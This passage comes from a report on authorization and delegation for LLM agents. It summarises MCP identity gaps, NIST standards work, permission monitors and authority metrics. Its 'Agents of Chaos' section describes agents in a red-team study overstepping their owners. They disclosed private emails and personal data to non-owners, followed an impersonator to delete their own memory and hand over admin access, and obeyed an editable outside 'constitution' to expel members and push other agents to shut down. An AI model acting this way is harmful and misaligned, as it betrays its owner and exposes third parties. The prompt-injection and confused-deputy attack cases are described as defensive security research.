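The paper also describes how an agent's identity can be lost before its request reaches a resource. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading standard for connecting language models to tools, began without authentication. Its developers later adopted OAuth, but this covers only the agent's connection to the MCP server, the program that offers it a tool. The server must then make its own request to the system behind the tool, such as the code-hosting site GitHub, and in October 2025 developers often relied on custom arrangements to authenticate that request. An agent could therefore identify itself correctly to the MCP server and still reach GitHub under another name.

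MCP also let any program register itself with a server and receive credentials, which made it easy to connect new tools but produced many anonymous clients. An agent registered this way has a technical identity, but nobody can trace it to an owner unless a register links the two. Agents that operate a browser or a desktop can avoid token checks altogether, because they click through the same pages as a person.

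For shared resources, the most serious gap in South's account is that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by a team. The user field in the token above holds only one name. Suppose the repair agent takes requests in a chat channel from the whole reliability team, including a trainee who may only restart test servers. If the token names the head of the team, the trainee's request runs with the head's permissions. If it names the trainee, the agent can't finish the work the head already assigned it. The company could issue a separate token for each request, but the agent would then have to keep the requests apart within one conversation.

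Standards bodies are working on these gaps but have not closed them. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a draft plan for a demonstration project that NIST published in February 2026. NIST starts from the premise that companies should treat agents as identifiable entities, and asks whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for a particular task. In March, responding to a separate NIST request for information on AI agent security, the OpenID Foundation (2026) wrote that current practices frequently violate basic security principles. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that more commenters on the draft plan wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them. He also said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts this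 kind of project.

For companies, NIST's August post recommends building on OAuth and SPIFFE, a standard for giving running programs verifiable identities. Newer standards would extend these across several systems. For consumers, the FIDO Alliance, known for passkeys, is looking at ways to give agents credentials tied to a user's identity. On 27 October, NIST followed its August post with ten design principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. They treat each agent as accountable in its own right, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. A company can therefore introduce tokens naming both user and agent on its own cluster now, but it can't expect an outside agent to carry one.

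### Whose instructions an agent accepts

The cluster can tell from a token whom the agent works for, but the agent must also decide whether the sender of a message may give it orders. Language models are poorly equipped for this because they receive their owner's instructions, other people's messages and the contents of documents as one stream of text. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, the scoping review mentioned earlier, notes that standard chat formats have a single "user" role for human input, and traces this format to systems that modelled a conversation as one person talking to one machine.

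*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports an experiment in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the same six agents and trying to make them misbehave. The agents ran in February 2026 on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the model Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage, a memory kept in files, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with full administrative rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. Each agent had an owner, the person who set it up and could change or revoke its permissions.

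The researchers often got what they asked for without impersonating anyone. One researcher, who didn't own Doug or Mira, asked them to list directories, create files and transfer data, and they did most of it without consulting their owner. Another told Ash that he urgently needed to find some lost emails and asked for a list. Ash gave him the sender, subject and message number of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number contained in an email, but disclosed the number, along with bank and medical details, when asked to forward the whole email.

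In these cases the agents lacked a firm rule about what a non-owner could ask for. They were not deceived about who was asking, and better identification would not have supplied the rule. A token naming both user and agent might even have been misleading. If Ash had used one to read the mailbox, the mail server would have logged Ash as acting for its owner, although another researcher wanted the emails. The user field shows who gave the agent its authority, but someone else may have prompted the action, here through a chat message and in Hardy's confused deputy example through a file name.

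Other cases did depend on identity. A researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and made privileged requests. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the display name as proof of identity. It followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings, change its own name and reassign administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which would partly solve the problem on Discord but be harder for agents that work across many platforms.

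An outsider can also gain control through a document that an agent treats as its own rules. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and store a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added special days on which agents had to behave in certain ways, along with a list of banned members. Ash refused the new instructions about half the time, but the researcher reworded them after each refusal until Ash complied. Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which exposed that agent to the same outsider.

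Agents also misjudged their own position. After Ash published researchers' names without permission, one of the researchers demanded that it leave the Discord server, and it agreed. Ash stayed after its owner reminded it that the server belonged to Ash and that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone. In another case, Ash disabled its email software to protect a secret for someone who was not its owner. This cut off the owner's setup but left the email containing the secret in the online mailbox. Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. A clear label on each message might not have prevented this, because the messages already carried Flux's user ID.

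The agents also resisted some attacks. Jarvis refused to alter email records directly, even though it shared storage with the mail server and a researcher argued that the storage must be shared for that purpose. Another agent rejected more than 14 attempts to gain authority through official-looking tags. Doug and Mira both rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. To check, they asked the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen, which confirmed that it belonged to their owner. They reached the right conclusion, but the check could not have exposed a thief, who would have given the same answer. Their agreement added little, because both relied on the same account.

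### What the cases can show

Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that weaknesses exist, and one successful attack is enough to prove that. Their cases also show the sequence of events in detail, including the step where an agent went wrong. In the impersonation case, the agent could check an ID but didn't do so in a new channel, so a designer can see that the check has to happen outside the conversation.

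The cases can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because the team did not document every unsuccessful attack. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one of them found the private-channel method. The cases also can't be used to rank the two models, because different people attacked different agents in different ways.

The setup probably made matters worse. OpenClaw's security guidance states that its agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to their chat channels. The researchers ignored this guidance and removed the usual restrictions on tools. Narrower permissions could have stopped Ash from deleting its memory even after it accepted a false owner. But the cases remain relevant because a company can easily misuse an agent in the same way by accident when it puts a personal assistant into a team's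 chat channel.

### Conflicting instructions from several people

People who are all entitled to use an assistant may still want different things from it. Members of a household may give one assistant conflicting temperature preferences, and an assistant at work may receive instructions from both a manager and that manager's own manager. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most coercively, none of which is a good basis for deciding who controls a server.

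The scoping review collected 118 cases of risk from 58 studies published between 2023 and 2026, more than half of them preprints. It classified 21 of the cases as breakdowns in authority and control of resources. Eighteen of these had evidence from the study itself, such as an experiment or a benchmark, and the other three rested on argument. These figures describe what researchers have written about and don't measure how often such problems occur. *Agents of Chaos* supplied eight of the 118 cases, more than any other study, so the review is not wholly independent support for that paper's findings.

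*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* divides the handling of instructions into three decisions: which person the assistant represents, whether an instruction or approval is valid for that person, and whether the resulting action stays within what that person may authorise. Tested systems such as Harness-MU and ClawNet keep records that link each user to a role and to particular resources, so the assistant can look up who may do what instead of inferring it from the tone of a message.

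On the cluster, the repair agent could use such a record to determine that it should follow the head of reliability rather than the trainee if they disagreed about restarting a production server. The ranking would have to be specific to the resource, because the head of marketing outranks most engineers in the company but has no say over the cluster. The ranking would not resolve a disagreement between two people of equal rank. Some proposals found in the review would resolve such conflicts with social choice theory, the mathematics of combining people's preferences. A formula could produce a compromise on room temperature, but a server cannot be partly restarted, and somebody would still have to choose the formula.

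Another possible rule is loyalty to one person. In one approach the review describes, an assistant negotiating for a user gives priority to that user's instructions and private limits when the other side applies pressure. However, an assistant that guards its user's interests closely may also refuse reasonable requests from others. Strict loyalty to one user would be the wrong rule for an agent in charge of a shared server, since the other users have claims on the server too.

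Of the 118 cases in the whole review, 32 (27%) had a remedy that researchers had built or tested, 70 (59%) had only a proposed remedy, and 16 (14%) had neither. The tested remedies also tend to cover only one stage of the work. In one benchmark with agents acting for different users, an invalid approval still led to a booking, and an attacker's false claim became part of a binding transaction. The review found no remedy shown to prevent such failures reliably from the first instruction to the final action.

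A system can lose track of a user's identity between those stages. The review cites an application in which two users worked in separate sessions but shared a cache, a temporary store of data. The cache did not distinguish between them, so it could mix up their information even when both were correctly logged in. Designers could attach a name to every instruction, preference and stored fact, and keep it there when the assistant summarises or reuses the material. But this means storing more information about who said what, and the review recommends measuring this increase alongside any reduction in errors.

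### What a valid token leaves open

Suppose the company does all this well, and the cost-cutting agent uses a valid token from the finance director to stop ten idle servers. The cluster accepts the request because the token permits the agent to stop idle servers. The director may still not have wanted the agent to stop spare servers in the middle of a release. Dominic Forrest of iProov raised this problem at an industry conference in 2026, according to Biometric Update, when he spoke about agents that present a valid passkey although nobody has verified the user's specific intent. Although iProov sells identity verification and has an interest in the answer, the problem he described is real.

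Part of the gap comes from the way people instruct agents. South points out that clicking a button in ordinary software clearly expresses what the user wants and can be recorded. With an agent, however, a user may provide a long email thread and a short instruction, or a scanned invoice and a voice message, and the agent has to work out how much authority the user meant to give. The token records the resulting permission, even if the agent misunderstood the request.

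NIST doubts that asking the user to approve each action works at scale. People who receive many requests start to approve them by reflex, and @IT reports NIST's concern that this weakens accountability, because the record contains approvals that involved no real decision. NIST points to an alternative in which the user approves a "flight plan" in advance and the system stops the agent if it departs from the plan. This would reduce requests, but the finance director would have to foresee the release when approving the plan.

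Even perfect identification would not have saved the release on the cluster, because each token describes one agent's authority and contains nothing about what the other agents are doing. The cluster could verify which agent started, stopped or restarted the servers and for whom, but it would still accept every request. The engineer who wakes up to the alarm would at least know whom to call. Agents could also benefit from reading this information. The agents in Anthropic's backend experiment assumed that somebody was sabotaging them. A verified name and user on each change might have suggested a conflicting assignment instead, though the agents would still have needed a way to decide whose turn it was.

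## Permissions on paper and the authority agents hold in practice

In the token shown earlier, the scope field lets the cost-cutting agent stop idle servers. Someone at the company has to turn that phrase into a check that software can run. The software could check only that the agent may use the stop command. It could also check which servers the agent has named, which part of the cluster they belong to, or where the instruction to stop them came from. The entry in the permission list may look the same whichever check the company chooses, but the agent's realized authority, meaning what it can bring about by any route the system leaves open, will differ.

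Companies often put rules for an agent in an instruction file, which the model reads as text and may not follow. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of such files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software. Someone who relies on these files to judge a company's control over its agents will probably overestimate it.

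### Access to a whole tool

The simplest permission is a list of the tools an agent may use. If the list includes a command that stops servers, the agent can stop any server the command can reach. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes current agent systems as all-or-nothing. A user who wants an agent to add one event to a calendar has to give it the whole calendar interface, which also lets it change and delete events. If the user asks it to find room for a meeting, it might delete another event. The permission would allow this, even with no attacker involved.

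A tool list is easy to write and read, and it rules out some actions, such as paying someone through a payment tool the agent doesn't have. But the owner of a shared resource learns little from the list, because three agents with the same stop command look identical on it even if each should stop only its own team's servers.

### Limits on a tool's arguments

A finer permission restricts the arguments, the values an agent supplies with a request, such as a server's name or the amount of a refund. Software for building agents usually checks the form of these values, such as whether an amount is a number. Passing that check does not mean the agent is allowed to pay that amount to that account.

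Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three widely used products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has. By default, none of them checks that a tool's argument values are authorised before running it. Developers can add such a check, so the audit does not show how many working systems lack one.

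In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic had a simulated model ask LangChain to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain carried out the change on a mock payment system. The same request failed when it passed through ScopeGate, a reference monitor that Mellafe Zuvic wrote for the study. ScopeGate works in five steps:

1. It refuses any tool that the policy does not list.
2. It compares restricted values, such as account numbers, with a list of approved values.
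3. For payments and refunds, it requires a valid amount between zero and a ceiling.
4. For actions that must not happen twice, it requires a key that identifies the request.
5. It allows the request only if all these checks succeed, and it treats an error as a refusal.

The approved values have to come from a person or system that the model cannot influence. Otherwise, a model that has read malicious text could add an attacker's account to the approved list and then pay it.

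ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorised requests in a prepared set, and 29 from a model that attacked it for 40 rounds and was told the reason for each refusal. It allowed all ten legitimate requests in a control test. These tests were small and were run by the person who built ScopeGate. The audit also has only one author, covers fixed versions of the code, and leaves out any checks Stripe may run on its own servers. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) used different methods and reached the same conclusion about the LangChain and LangGraph defaults, but it did not cover the other two products.

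The missing check matters more if models often make unauthorised requests. In a companion benchmark by the same author, hidden instructions presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. The benchmark counts attempts in a sandbox rather than actual losses, and both groups had exceptions. Still, companies have a reason to give high-volume work to cheaper models, where the check would be needed most.

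### Permissions for parts of a resource

A limit on a tool's arguments applies only to that tool. Suppose an agent can shut down one of the cluster's servers with a stop command, a program that adjusts the number of servers, or a web console. The company would have to write the same limit three times and keep the versions consistent. Sharma and Grossman's framework, AC4A, avoids this by attaching the permission to the resource.

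Each application describes its resources as a tree. A calendar might have years at the top, then months, then days, and a permission for a month covers all its days. The application also defines actions, such as read, write and create. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, so a user can let an agent read June 2026 and do nothing else.

When the agent makes a request, a function supplied by the application works out which permissions the request needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the agent has:

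Remaining = Need − Have

If the agent's permissions leave any part of any action uncovered, AC4A refuses the request and shows the user what is missing. Suppose an agent that can read only January asks for events from 1 January to 15 February. The application can translate this request into 46 individual days, which leaves 15 days uncovered, or round it up to two whole months, which leaves all of February uncovered. Rounding is simpler for the application, but the user then has to grant about two more weeks than the agent needs.

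In a demonstration, Sharma and Grossman gave an agent read access to a calendar for June 2026. AC4A blocked the agent's attempts to read July and to add an event on 29 June. Later, it let the agent search for flights but blocked it from booking one until the user approved that flight, and from accessing the credit card until the user allowed that too. The same permissions worked when the agent used a browser, where AC4A covered the forbidden parts of the page before the agent could see them.

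On the example cluster, the company could let the cost-cutting agent stop servers only in the general pool, and it could keep the release's spare servers in another. That would have prevented the accident if somebody had put the ten servers in the right pool.

AC4A depends on similar work by application developers, who have to state correctly what each request touches and update this whenever the application changes. Sharma and Grossman consider this its most significant practical limitation. The workload could be large. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol. Omissions can also expose information on a web page, because AC4A leaves any unmapped element visible, on the assumption that most elements are headings and menus.

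AC4A also has no direct way to express a condition such as "purchases under $200", which ScopeGate's ceiling handles easily. AC4A's permissions last until somebody removes them. If a user lets an agent write to a date so that it can move one meeting, then a week later the agent can still delete another meeting on that date.

Users can ask a language model to draft the permissions, and in YOLO mode the system applies the drafts without anyone's approval. Sharma and Grossman say this mode offers no security beyond a log. The mode also breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule that the policy must come from outside the model's reach.

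### Rules about where information came from

ScopeGate and AC4A both check a request without using information about the events that led to it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SEAgent, a framework that takes those events into account. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every agent and no agent can waive them.

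As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of how information flows between users, agents, tools and databases. Each agent, tool and database has labels. A tool's labels describe, among other things, how sensitive its action is and whether its output is private or comes from an unverified source. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against its rules. Each rule specifies a path through the graph, the labels that make that path dangerous, and whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user.

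In one example, a user installs a search agent from an outside source, and hidden instructions in that agent direct it to ask the smart-lock agent to open the front door. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the lock agent does, so this is a confused deputy attack. A check of the lock agent's permissions would find nothing wrong. SEAgent detects a path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool and blocks the request, no matter how many agents relay it.

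On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter hidden malicious instructions, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an undefended agent, 0.8% of the time against one defended by IsolateGPT, and never against one defended by SEAgent. In a separate test of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two. Both involved Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled as an unverified source. They suggest that labelling it as trusted would avoid the problem, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would also remove the protection against malicious instructions placed there.

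The evidence for several agents working together is weaker. Ji and colleagues tested the front-door attack as a single case. When they ran SEAgent on a larger multi-agent benchmark, they switched off the labels and rules and measured only its speed, cost and task success. Those tests do not show how often the rules would stop legitimate cooperation. SEAgent also allows an action if no rule matches it, whereas ScopeGate refuses. Its labels do not change while the agents work, so a verified agent stays verified even if it starts to misbehave.

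### Measuring what participants can bring about

A company may use several of these designs at once, and a restriction in one place has no effect if another route leads to the same result. Chen and colleagues built AuthorityLens to measure what remains possible when all the controls operate together. They start with results and then identify the participants who can produce them.

An outcome is a result the researchers have chosen to measure, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace. Its definition includes the starting conditions and a test for completion. For example, deploying software counts only if the running application changes. Requesting or approving a deployment may contribute to the outcome but is not an outcome itself.

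A group of principals is sufficient for an outcome if the system lets them bring it about together. It is a minimal sufficient coalition if removing any member would make it insufficient, so it never includes onlookers. Granting a login last year does not make a manager a member either, because AuthorityLens treats existing grants as part of the starting conditions and counts only new decisions.

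Agents can start and stop while the system's settings stay the same. AuthorityLens therefore collects the minimal coalitions from every state the settings allow and calculates three measures from them.

**System Authority** is the share of listed outcomes that at least one coalition can bring about:

v = achievable outcomes / all listed outcomes

**Authority Separation** is the average number of participants that an achievable outcome requires. If m(x) is the size of the smallest coalition for outcome x, then

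m̄ = Σ m(x) / achievable outcomes

**Principal Authority** measures how much one participant can do. If d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for x that includes participant p, then

a(p) = Σ [1 / d(p, x)] / all listed outcomes

A participant scores 1 if it can bring about an outcome alone, ½ if it needs one other participant, and 0 if it cannot help.

The bank example from the first section illustrates the measures. Its list contains one outcome, the compensation reaching the client's account.

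| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions | System Authority | Authority Separation | Principal Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case handler has no access to payments | None | 0 | Undefined | Handler 0 |
| The handler can pay | {handler} | 1 | 1 | Handler 1 |
| Two handlers can each pay | {handler 1}, {handler 2} | 1 | 1 | 1 each |
| The handler requests and a reviewer approves | {handler, reviewer} | 1 | 2 | ½ each |

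Giving the handler access to payments raises System Authority because the bank can now do something it could not before. Adding the reviewer raises Authority Separation but leaves System Authority unchanged. The Principal Authority scores of the two independent handlers add up to 2 because each score measures what a participant can do, not its share of a fixed total.

### Thirteen configurations of three coding agents

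Chen and colleagues applied these measures to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode, and Google's Gemini CLI. They tested 13 configurations against a list of 599 outcomes, which ranged from reading private files to rotating passwords and deploying software. They read the source code to find the possible routes and ran the operations in controlled environments.

| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | Achievable by one participant alone | Authority Separation | Main assistant's Principal Authority |
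|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 597 | 318 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex Auto | 597 | 318 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build | 537 | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini Default, model review | 552 | 11 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 1.692 | 0.603 |
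| Gemini Auto-edit, model review | 552 | 11 | 2.672 | 0.364 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini Yolo, model review | 552 | 11 | 1.993 | 0.468 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 1.092 | 0.121 |
| Gemini Plan, model review | 76 | 11 | 1.947 | 0.071 |

The name of Codex's Full Access mode suggests that it lets the system do much more. In fact, it raised the number of achievable outcomes only from 597 to 599, by adding a password change and the activation of a group membership. The larger change was in who had to take part. In Ask mode, the assistant could bring about 318 outcomes alone, or 53% of the list, and needed the user's approval for another 279. In Full Access, it could bring about all 599 alone. Its score in Ask mode is

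(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 457.5 / 599 ≈ 0.764

The user's score in Ask mode is about 0.233, all of it from the 279 shared outcomes. If a company switches to Full Access, it gains two outcomes, but the user loses their veto over the 279 shared ones.

In Auto mode, a reviewing model called the Guardian takes the user's place. Its score is 0.457, almost twice the user's, because it can also produce 134 outcomes on its own. Most of these only read information, which a reviewer needs to do, but some change the state of the system. A company that adds a reviewer should check what the reviewer can do on its own.

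Plan mode limited the main agent's authority in Gemini but not in OpenCode, so an operator cannot judge that authority by the mode's name. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the agent's file editor but leaves it access to the command line. The agent could therefore still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode, each without another agent's help. Gemini's Plan mode removes the command line, which reduced the number of outcomes its agent could bring about from 552 to 76.

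Gemini's optional model review makes a second model approve most actions. This raised Authority Separation by nearly one participant in every mode and left System Authority unchanged. Because the measure counts the reviewing model the same as a person, Yolo mode with model review has a higher Authority Separation than Default mode without it (1.993 against 1.857), even though Default needs the user's confirmation for 473 outcomes and Yolo for only seven. A company that wants people to stay in control should check which participants are people before comparing the averages.

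The results depend on which outcomes Chen and colleagues chose to list. The list contains 146 outcomes about files and content but only 45 about data systems. Each outcome has equal weight, so reading a private file counts as much as deploying software to customers. They describe equal weighting as a convention and give a way to use other weights. A bank or hospital would also need its own list, since its most important outcomes may not appear on this one.

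The scores also measure only what is possible, so an agent that could delete every file but never does gets the same score as one that deletes files every day. The tests supplied the reviewer's approval as an input, so they do not measure whether a reviewer would have refused. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people accept most permission prompts, so an approval counted as a full participant may involve little review. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, recommend that evaluations cover both how agents behave and which unauthorised effects remain possible. A company could use AuthorityLens to assess the possible effects, but it would need behavioural tests such as *ClashBench* to find out what its agents do with their authority.

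Finally, the scores apply to particular versions of products that change often. The researchers examined Codex's code as it stood in August 2026, and a later update could add or remove routes. They may also have missed some routes, which could only raise System Authority and lower the number of required participants. In September, they privately reported weaknesses in command checks to OpenAI and OpenCode, and fixes could also change the scores.

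### When an added agent duplicates authority

People often add an agent to a system believing that dividing the work also divides the power. In the bank, the second handler had the same authority to pay as the first, and only the reviewer divided that authority.

Chen and colleagues found a good deal of duplication in the coding agents. A Codex assistant can start others, each with the same score as the original, 0.764 in Ask mode and 1.000 in Full Access. If an assistant in Full Access starts nine others, ten agents can each bring about all 599 outcomes alone. System Authority and Authority Separation stay the same, so an operator who watched only those two figures would not notice the change.

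An added agent's role name can also be misleading. OpenCode's Explore subagent is for looking around a codebase, which sounds harmless, but it scored 0.896, the same as the main agent. Gemini's subagents varied more. In modes with command-line access and no model review, the Generalist matched the main assistant, the Investigator scored 0.115 because it could only read, and the help agent scored zero. A subagent can therefore receive less authority than the main agent, depending on the rules for handing over work.

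Duplicate authority can be useful, since another repair agent can restart the servers if one fails at night, but it also makes control harder to see and to withdraw. Suppose the company's repair agent starts four copies of itself, all with permission to restart servers. To prevent restarts during a release, an engineer now has to find and stop five agents. If one of them restarts a server, she cannot tell from permissions alone which one did it.

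### When modest permissions combine

Authority can also grow without anyone granting a powerful permission. Suppose the repair agent is allowed to read crash reports, which sometimes contain customers' details, and save its notes in a shared folder. The cost-cutting agent is allowed to read that folder and email a weekly summary to an outside consultant. Customers' details can now leave the company, although nobody decided that they should. An owner who reviewed the two agents separately could reasonably approve every permission.

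Ji and colleagues describe an older version of this problem on Android phones. One app can read a user's Gmail credentials but has no internet access. If it passes them to a second app, which has internet access but no permission to read the credentials directly, the second app can send them to an outsider. The apps in this example cooperate on purpose, but the cluster's agents could do the same by accident.

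A single agent can also combine its own permissions. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) includes a test in which an agent is authorised only to summarise, but its tools can also read, encode and write. The test records which tools the agent uses, whether it opens sensitive files, and what it discloses. Checking each tool separately might show that every step was permissible without revealing that the agent had gone beyond its task.

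One of SEAgent's rules addresses part of this problem by blocking an email if highly sensitive personal data has passed from another tool to the agent sending it. But the rule covers only the email tool, so the company would need other rules for chat messages and file uploads. SEAgent also clears its graph after each round of work and restores only the links that its memory component selects as relevant. If the repair agent wrote its notes on Monday and the cost-cutting agent read them on Friday, the rule would work only if the company had labeled the tool that reads the shared folder as a source of sensitive personal data.

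Zhou and Zhang describe another approach, Bounded Agents, which keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. It relies on someone having listed the dangerous combinations and on the system deciding one request at a time. If the system considered two agents' requests at once, each could seem harmless because the other would not yet be in the history. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and list how to limit combined authority among the field's main unsolved problems.

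AuthorityLens could help a company find such combinations. The company would add "customers' details reach an outside recipient" to its list of outcomes and look for coalitions that can cause it. The search should find the repair agent and the cost-cutting agent together. But because this coalition has two members, the outcome would count towards Authority Separation as a reviewed payment does. The second participant at the bank is there to refuse a bad payment, whereas neither agent on the cluster knows that it is contributing to the disclosure, so neither has a reason to refuse. The company therefore has to check, for each coalition, whether any member would recognise the outcome and could stop it.

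## How authority changes as work is handed from agent to agent

An agent's permissions stay the same when it receives work from another agent, but the limits on that particular job can get lost. Suppose the head of reliability asks a supervisor agent to find out why the shop's checkout page is slow. She sets the authorization boundary of her request by letting it restart web servers but requiring her approval for any action on the database servers. The supervisor gives the log files to one subagent and the restarts to the repair agent, which sees only the supervisor's summary. If the summary reads "restart whatever is slow", the repair agent has no instruction to get approval before acting on the database servers.

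Tallam calls the general problem authorization propagation and stresses that it can arise without an attacker. The two simplest rules for passing on authority both fail. If every agent inherits the full authority of the person who started the work, a subagent assigned to read logs can also restart servers. An agent that relies only on its own standing permissions may be unable to finish the task.

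According to Tallam, a better rule must meet four conditions. Each agent's authority needs limits that a reviewer can check. Authority must not build up along the chain. The person who started the work must be entitled to the access, but her entitlement alone must not give that access to every agent downstream. And someone must be able to withdraw the delegation at any point.

The company also has to decide when to check authority. A check at the start misses later changes, such as a person leaving the project. A check at every access catches them but may stop the work halfway. A check before delivery keeps the result from someone who has lost the right to see it, but the agents' work is then wasted. Tallam favours checking at every access.

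In a long chain of agents, even a correct refusal of access can lead to a misleading answer. In one of Tallam's examples, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. The retrieval agent can open the deal's main files but not a restricted memo about a possible liability. The analyst may be entitled to a partial summary, but it must not look complete, so the agents have to pass the refusal back up the chain as well as obey it.

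### Tokens that can only be narrowed

Attenuation is the rule that a recipient gets no more authority than the sender has. It is easiest to enforce with a capability token, which lets whoever presents it do what it permits. The token described earlier, which names both user and agent, comes from a central login service, but the holder of a capability token can add limits to it and pass it on without contacting the issuer.

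Macaroons, a format from 2014, work this way. They rely on a standard function, H(key, message), that produces a short code nobody can calculate without the key. On the example cluster, three agents might narrow a macaroon as follows:

1. The cluster gives the supervisor a token to restart web servers. It calculates the signature s₀ = H(K, "restart web servers"), where K is a secret key that only the cluster knows.
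2. The supervisor adds the condition "servers 10 to 19 only" and replaces the signature with s₁ = H(s₀, "servers 10 to 19 only"). It gives the repair agent the new token without s₀.
3. The repair agent adds "server 12 only, before 02:30", calculates s₂ = H(s₁, "server 12 only, before 02:30"), and gives the result to a helper.

When the helper asks for a restart, the cluster recalculates the signatures in order, starting from K, and checks the request against every condition. The helper can add conditions but not delete them, because removing the last one would require s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. The cluster doesn't have to trust anything the agents wrote to one another.

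Checking such a chain takes little time. Tallam cites a newer format whose test software took 0.049 milliseconds per check and rejected all 600 attempted attacks.

But a macaroon only prevents agents from widening a token's authority. It doesn't require them to narrow it, so a supervisor can pass on its own token unchanged. The user's limits can also be lost before the first token is issued. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service would accept that credential as valid and deliver the message to Bob.

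Narrow tokens can also combine to grant more authority than the user intended. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who wants one item and an agent that delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. The user may receive two items even though neither agent exceeds its limit. For anything that agents can use up, such as a budget, someone has to keep a shared count of what they have used as well as narrow the tokens.

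### Withdrawing authority

If a service checks only a token's expiry time, withdrawing the delegation has no effect until then. An agent that performs v operations per second with T seconds left on its token can still carry out up to

v × T

operations. At five operations a second with ten minutes left, that is 3,000. Tallam cites a proposal to require a fresh check after every n operations instead, which caps the excess at n however fast the agent works.

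A harder question is who should lose authority when an agent has more than one source of it. Suppose both the reliability supervisor and the deployment agent have authorised the repair agent to restart web servers, and the repair agent has passed that authority to a helper. The release team now withdraws its delegation. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should lose authority only if every path to it from a trusted starting point used the withdrawn delegation:

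T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the graph of all delegations, e is the delegation being withdrawn, and reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point by a chain of valid delegations. The backslash means "without". The rule compares the agents that had authority before the withdrawal with those that still have it after.

| Withdrawn delegation | Agents that lose authority |
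|---|---|
| Deployment agent to repair agent | None |
| Reliability supervisor to repair agent | None |
| Both at once | Repair agent and helper |

Programmers could easily get the last row wrong. Software that works out each withdrawal separately and then combines the results would revoke nobody's authority, because it calculates each result as if the other delegation still stood.

Simpler methods can remove too much authority or too little. If the system cuts off the recipient and everything below it, the repair agent and helper stop working even though the reliability supervisor still authorises them. If the helper belongs to a contractor and the system searches only the company's own agents, the helper may keep authority it should lose.

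Liu and colleagues tested their rule on workflows built with LangGraph, running 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the combinations, at least one agent had several sources of authority. The rule gave the right answer in all 500 runs. In 320 cases, it let a properly authorised agent continue when cutting off everything below the recipient would have stopped that agent. The repeated runs add little variety, so the evidence covers only 25 combinations. It also does not show how common shared agents are in companies.

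The rule suits cases where either source alone is enough. If both teams had to approve a restart, losing either approval should end the permission, and VERA would need a different formula. VERA also relies on another system to deliver withdrawal notices, and a service that hasn't received the notice will keep accepting requests.

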